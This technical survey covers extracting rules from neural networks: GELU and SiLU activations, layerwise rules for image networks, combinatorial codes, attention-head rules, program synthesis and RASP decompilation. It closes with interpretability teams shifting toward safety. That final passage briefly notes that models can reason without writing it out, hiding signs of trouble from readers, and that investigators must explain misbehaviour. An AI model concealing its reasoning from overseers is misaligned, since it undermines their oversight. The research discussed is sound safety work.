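Most rule extraction methods date from a time when networks were small. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 81 distinct methods and report that most were proposed for networks with at most three hidden layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still common in experiments, has twelve layers, each with two processing stages. DeepRED and ECLAIRE accept networks of any depth, but depth is only one of the difficulties.

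### Activation functions that dip below zero

Many modern networks use the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) or the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU) instead of the logistic sigmoid. Both multiply the net input by a number between 0 and 1:

SiLU(net) = net × sigmoid(net)

GELU(net) = net × Φ(net)

Here Φ(net) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most net. GPT-2 uses GELU and the Llama language models use SiLU. Both functions are smooth and have no upper limit, since they approach the net input as it grows. As the net input decreases below zero, both functions fall to a minimum and then rise back towards zero. SiLU has its minimum of −0.278 at a net input of −1.278, and GELU has its minimum of −0.170 at −0.752.

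The unit h1 from the four-input example network, with net input 2x1 + 2x2 − 3, shows what this does to rules.

| Inputs on | Net input | Sigmoid | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.004 |
| one | −1 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| both | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

With SiLU, switching on one input lowers the activation, and switching on the other then raises it. The condition "activation at least −0.2" therefore holds when both inputs are off or both are on, which no single threshold unit can compute. Tsukimoto's test fails here because it relies on the lowest net input giving the lowest activation. The lowest net input, −3, gives −0.14, which is above −0.2, so the test would wrongly show that the condition always holds.

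This problem is fairly easy to fix. Cuts at zero or above are safe, because both functions are negative for negative net inputs and rise steadily for positive ones. A negative cut becomes two cuts on the net input. For example, SiLU is at least −0.2 when the net input is at most −2.40 or at least −0.54, and the older methods can describe each condition. Methods that learn decision trees from recorded activations need no fix, since they don't depend on the function's shape.

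SiLU's lack of an upper limit is harder to handle. A sigmoid unit that is fully on contributes its output weight to the next unit. A SiLU unit has an activation of 4.97 at a net input of 5 and 50 at a net input of 50, so a single "on" state would cover contributions that differ tenfold. Discrete levels can still replace the activations, but the range they have to cover depends on the data, and a new case can fall far outside it.

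### Inputs and units without a clear meaning

Even exact rules would be hard to read. A rule about loans has conditions that people understand, such as a salary above 100,000. But an image network receives the brightness of each pixel, and a language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rule such as "if pixel 312 is bright and pixel 340 is dark" could be correct and still explain nothing, and it might fail if the same picture moved one pixel to the left.

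El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that decompositional methods assume each hidden unit corresponds to a meaningful concept, whereas networks tend to spread a concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. For deep networks they prefer pedagogical methods, which avoid the problem by ignoring the units, though they accept that the resulting rules only approximate the network. A decompositional method might instead use patterns across groups of units as the intermediate conditions in its rules.

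### Rules for each layer of an image network

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, put this objection to the test. In a convolutional layer, many units apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, to different patches of an image. The method picks one unit per filter and looks for an M-of-N rule that describes it:

1. Choose the cut on the unit's activation that gives the most information about the network's answer.
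2. For each unit that feeds into it, choose the cut that gives the most information about the condition from step 1. Add "not" if the weight is negative.
3. Sort these conditions by the size of their weights.
4. For every N, take the first N conditions and try every M.
5. Keep the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

The error is the share of test images on which the rule and the unit disagree. The complexity is the logarithm of the number of conditions the rule would have in DNF, divided by the largest value possible for that number of inputs. A higher β therefore gives shorter rules.

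In a network that recognises items of clothing, one first-layer unit reads a patch of five by five pixels. The longest rule for this unit was "at least 5 of 13 conditions". A moderate penalty shortened it to "at least 3 of 4" and raised the error by about 70%. A heavy penalty cut it to one condition and raised the error to five times the original. The condition from step 1 gave only 0.015 bits of information about the network's answer, out of a possible 1 bit for a yes/no condition, so even a perfect rule for this unit would explain almost nothing about the output by itself.

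The rules for the final layer were much better. The table gives their average fidelity to the output units, without a penalty on complexity and with a small one:

| Images | Fidelity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.70 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

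Some of these rules used only 3 of the 128 units in the previous layer. The percentages make the rules look somewhat better than they are, because each digit appears in only about a tenth of the images. If an output unit is on only for its own digit, a rule that always gives "no" already has about 90% fidelity.

Rule extraction worked poorly inside the networks. On the digits, the layer just before the output was the hardest to describe with rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many inputs are too weak individually to be included in a rule but matter together. Rules for the first two layers could be much shorter when those layers used tanh instead of ReLU, possibly because tanh levels off, so fewer inputs have a slight effect. If so, GELU and SiLU should be closer to ReLU. Results also depended on training, as even the final layer had no accurate rules of any length in a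 network whose earlier layers had learned to reconstruct images.

The method describes each layer separately and does not combine the descriptions into one for the whole network. Each layer's rules take the network's real activations as input, not the output of the previous layer's rules, so errors cannot build up across layers. Combining the rules would also be difficult because the same unit can have a different cut in every rule that mentions it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic but may be useful for its final layer.

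The final-layer rules agreed with the network almost perfectly on ordinary images of digits, but they can disagree with it often on images designed to fool it. In another of their experiments, the network got all 1,000 slightly altered images wrong, while the rules got 376 right, so the two disagreed on at least 376 images.

### Conditions coded across groups of units

If concepts are spread over several units, a method could try to read the groups directly. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained ReLU networks on DNF formulas, so they knew which conjunctions each network had to compute. They found that a network tends to compute each conjunction in a set of hidden units, called its code. Each unit in the code receives the conjunction's inputs and computes the conjunction. Codes for different conjunctions can share units.

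A small network in this style has four on/off inputs and three hidden units:

u1 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

u2 = ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1)

u3 = ReLU(c + d − 1)

The network outputs yes when u1 + u2 + u3 is at least 1.5. The code for "a and b" is u1 and u2, and the code for "c and d" is u2 and u3. If a and b are on, both units in their code have an activation of 1, and the sum is 2. If a and c are on, only the shared unit u2 is active, and the sum is 1, which is below the threshold. The network therefore computes "(a and b) or (c and d)".

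Describing each unit separately gives "at least 2 of {a, b, c, d}" for u2. This is correct, but it matches neither conjunction in the formula, and a reader would probably call the unit uninterpretable. Sharing units between conjunctions is unnecessary in such a small network, but it lets a larger one store more conjunctions than it has units. For example, ten units form 45 different pairs, and each pair could encode a conjunction. Sharing also causes interference, since a unit that helps encode several conjunctions can be active when one of those conjunctions is false.

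Adler and colleagues find the codes from the signs of the weights, without recording any activations. For formulas without "not", and for a simple one-dimensional vision task, they could read out the codes and the whole computation that uses them, so in these cases extraction yields rules for the output. They found the same kind of coding in networks trained on formulas with "not", but did not read it out in full. Accuracy broke down as the formulas grew, which they attribute to a limit on how many codes fit into a given number of units.

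Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose splitting each layer's weights into two matrices, one that decodes the previous layer's codes into separate concepts and one that encodes these concepts into new codes. So far they have tried this only on slightly larger networks, such as one with an extra layer before the hidden layer. Their networks also learned tasks that have a short logical formula, and the tasks a language model learns may not have one.

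### Rules for attention heads

Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary units with layers of attention heads. For each token, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, then uses these weights to combine information from those tokens. The head gives each of these tokens a score s, and the token's weight is proportional to e^s.

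Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules for the heads of GPT-2 small. Their rules concern features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for the purpose, rewrites a long list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection, and each pattern is a feature. They describe three forms of rule:

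- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one thing follows another, at any distance. For instance, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses a feature. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" works against "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One first-layer feature was more active when the word "games" appeared several times.

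Absence rules arise because the weights always add up to 1. Suppose a relevant word has a score of 2 and nine other words each have a score of 0. The relevant word's weight is e² / (e² + 9) = 0.45. If a distracting word with a score of 3 joins them, the weight drops to 0.20. Friedman and colleagues found distracting words for more than a quarter of the features. For example, the word "twitter" suppresses a feature for the end of web addresses in this way. Features are usually interpreted by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly, which would hardly reveal such exceptions.

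To find skip-gram rules, the method takes the 100 earlier-token features that most promote an output feature and pairs each with the 100 current-token features that attend to it most. It then ranks the 10,000 pairs and joins the top ones with "or" to form a DNF whose conjunctions each have two conditions. About 100 pairs describe most features well, although the rules get worse in later layers. The test was lenient because it compared each feature's 100 strongest activations with 100 cases in which the feature was inactive. The test left out the intermediate activations, where a yes/no description of a smooth quantity is most likely to fail.

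Each of these rules describes a single attention head. Friedman and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the rules across heads and layers, and to include the layers of ordinary units.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced the rules with short Python programs. They showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, examples of where a head puts its weight, and asked it for a program that predicts this from the text. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, at a cost of about $150, and then chose the best program in the collection for each head. The measure of fit was

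sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

where each pair consists of the real and the predicted weight. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the fit is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%. The median fit was as high as 70%. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced real weights in the models with the programs, starting with the best fits. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by as little as 16% on average. With 30% to 40% replaced, scores on question-answering tests did not fall significantly. They infer that the programs capture almost everything those heads do.

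The paper's comparison makes this doubtful. Deleting the same heads had nearly the same effect on the question-answering tests as replacing them with programs, until about half of GPT-2's heads were gone, or a third of those in TinyLlama, a small Llama-style model. Many of the best-fitting programs put most of the weight on the first token, which is a pattern often found in heads that contribute little. The programs do better than deletion only after that point, among heads that matter more and fit less well. The programs also predict only which tokens a head attends to, and the network's own weights still determine what information it passes on, so this method, too, describes only parts of the network.

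### Whole programs from small transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) first translates the whole network into a program in a variant of RASP. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as "select earlier positions that match this one" and "average over the selected positions". The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations, can be replaced by fixed linear ones. The translation keeps activations as numbers, so smooth functions cause no rounding error.

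The exact program is useless to a reader because its size grows exponentially with depth, much as a flat DNF does. The method therefore removes every part that has little effect on the output and, where it can, replaces the remaining matrices and functions with simple standard ones. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. For a one-layer network that does the same task, it reduced a 56-line program to an equivalent three-line one.

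One extracted program copies a string in which no token repeats. In its two main steps, it labels every position with the token before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current token and outputs the token there. To continue a copy of "k b t" after "b", it finds the position labeled "b" and outputs the token there, "t". The second step uses the result of the first, so the program shows how two layers work together.

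Another network learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Its program counts brackets and amounts to three rules:

- An opening bracket may follow if fewer than four brackets are still open.
- A closing bracket may follow if at least one is open.
- The string may end if none is open.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Extraction worked only for networks that could handle the longer inputs:

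| | Tasks with networks that handled longer inputs | Programs extracted | Other tasks | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A program counted as a success if it made the same predictions as the network at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the other networks had learned a patchwork of shortcuts that no short program could match. They think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but that it might contain simple programs for particular tasks. The two-step copying mechanism does occur in real language models.

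### Better features or less ambitious goals

The hopeful view is that composition has failed on large networks because researchers were combining the wrong pieces. Several results from 2026 suggest that better ones exist. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares two ways of recovering the components of a transformer whose true components are known by design. One is a sparse autoencoder, which learns features that rebuild a layer's output. The other is a transcoder, which learns features that reproduce what the layer does to its input, and its features were 53% more similar to the true components than the autoencoder's were.

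Single units may also be easier to interpret than is often assumed. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises work by the company Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most units had a single identifiable role. The title of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) identifies three attention heads that represent a token by its relation to other tokens, regardless of which token it is. A condition like "same as the first item" would be far more useful in a rule than a list of words.

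But better features alone would not make flat rules feasible, because substitution multiplies the rules at every layer. Even if each feature needed only two rules, each with two conditions on features of the layer below, twelve layers would give 2^4095 rules. Any workable account therefore has to keep the features as named conditions. Friedman and colleagues suggest training the features so that the rules between them are short, but the features would still need names.

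Sceptics think a complete account of a large model is out of practical reach. Research teams at two leading AI companies no longer make it their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which is decompositional extraction on a very large scale. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

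The team has also begun to study models at different levels of abstraction, partly because, according to Lindsey, safety work needs interpretability now. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Investigators also need to find out why a model misbehaved, and an explanation of one incident can be right even if nobody can explain the rest of the model. The change of priorities therefore suggests that a complete set of rules is not coming soon, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.
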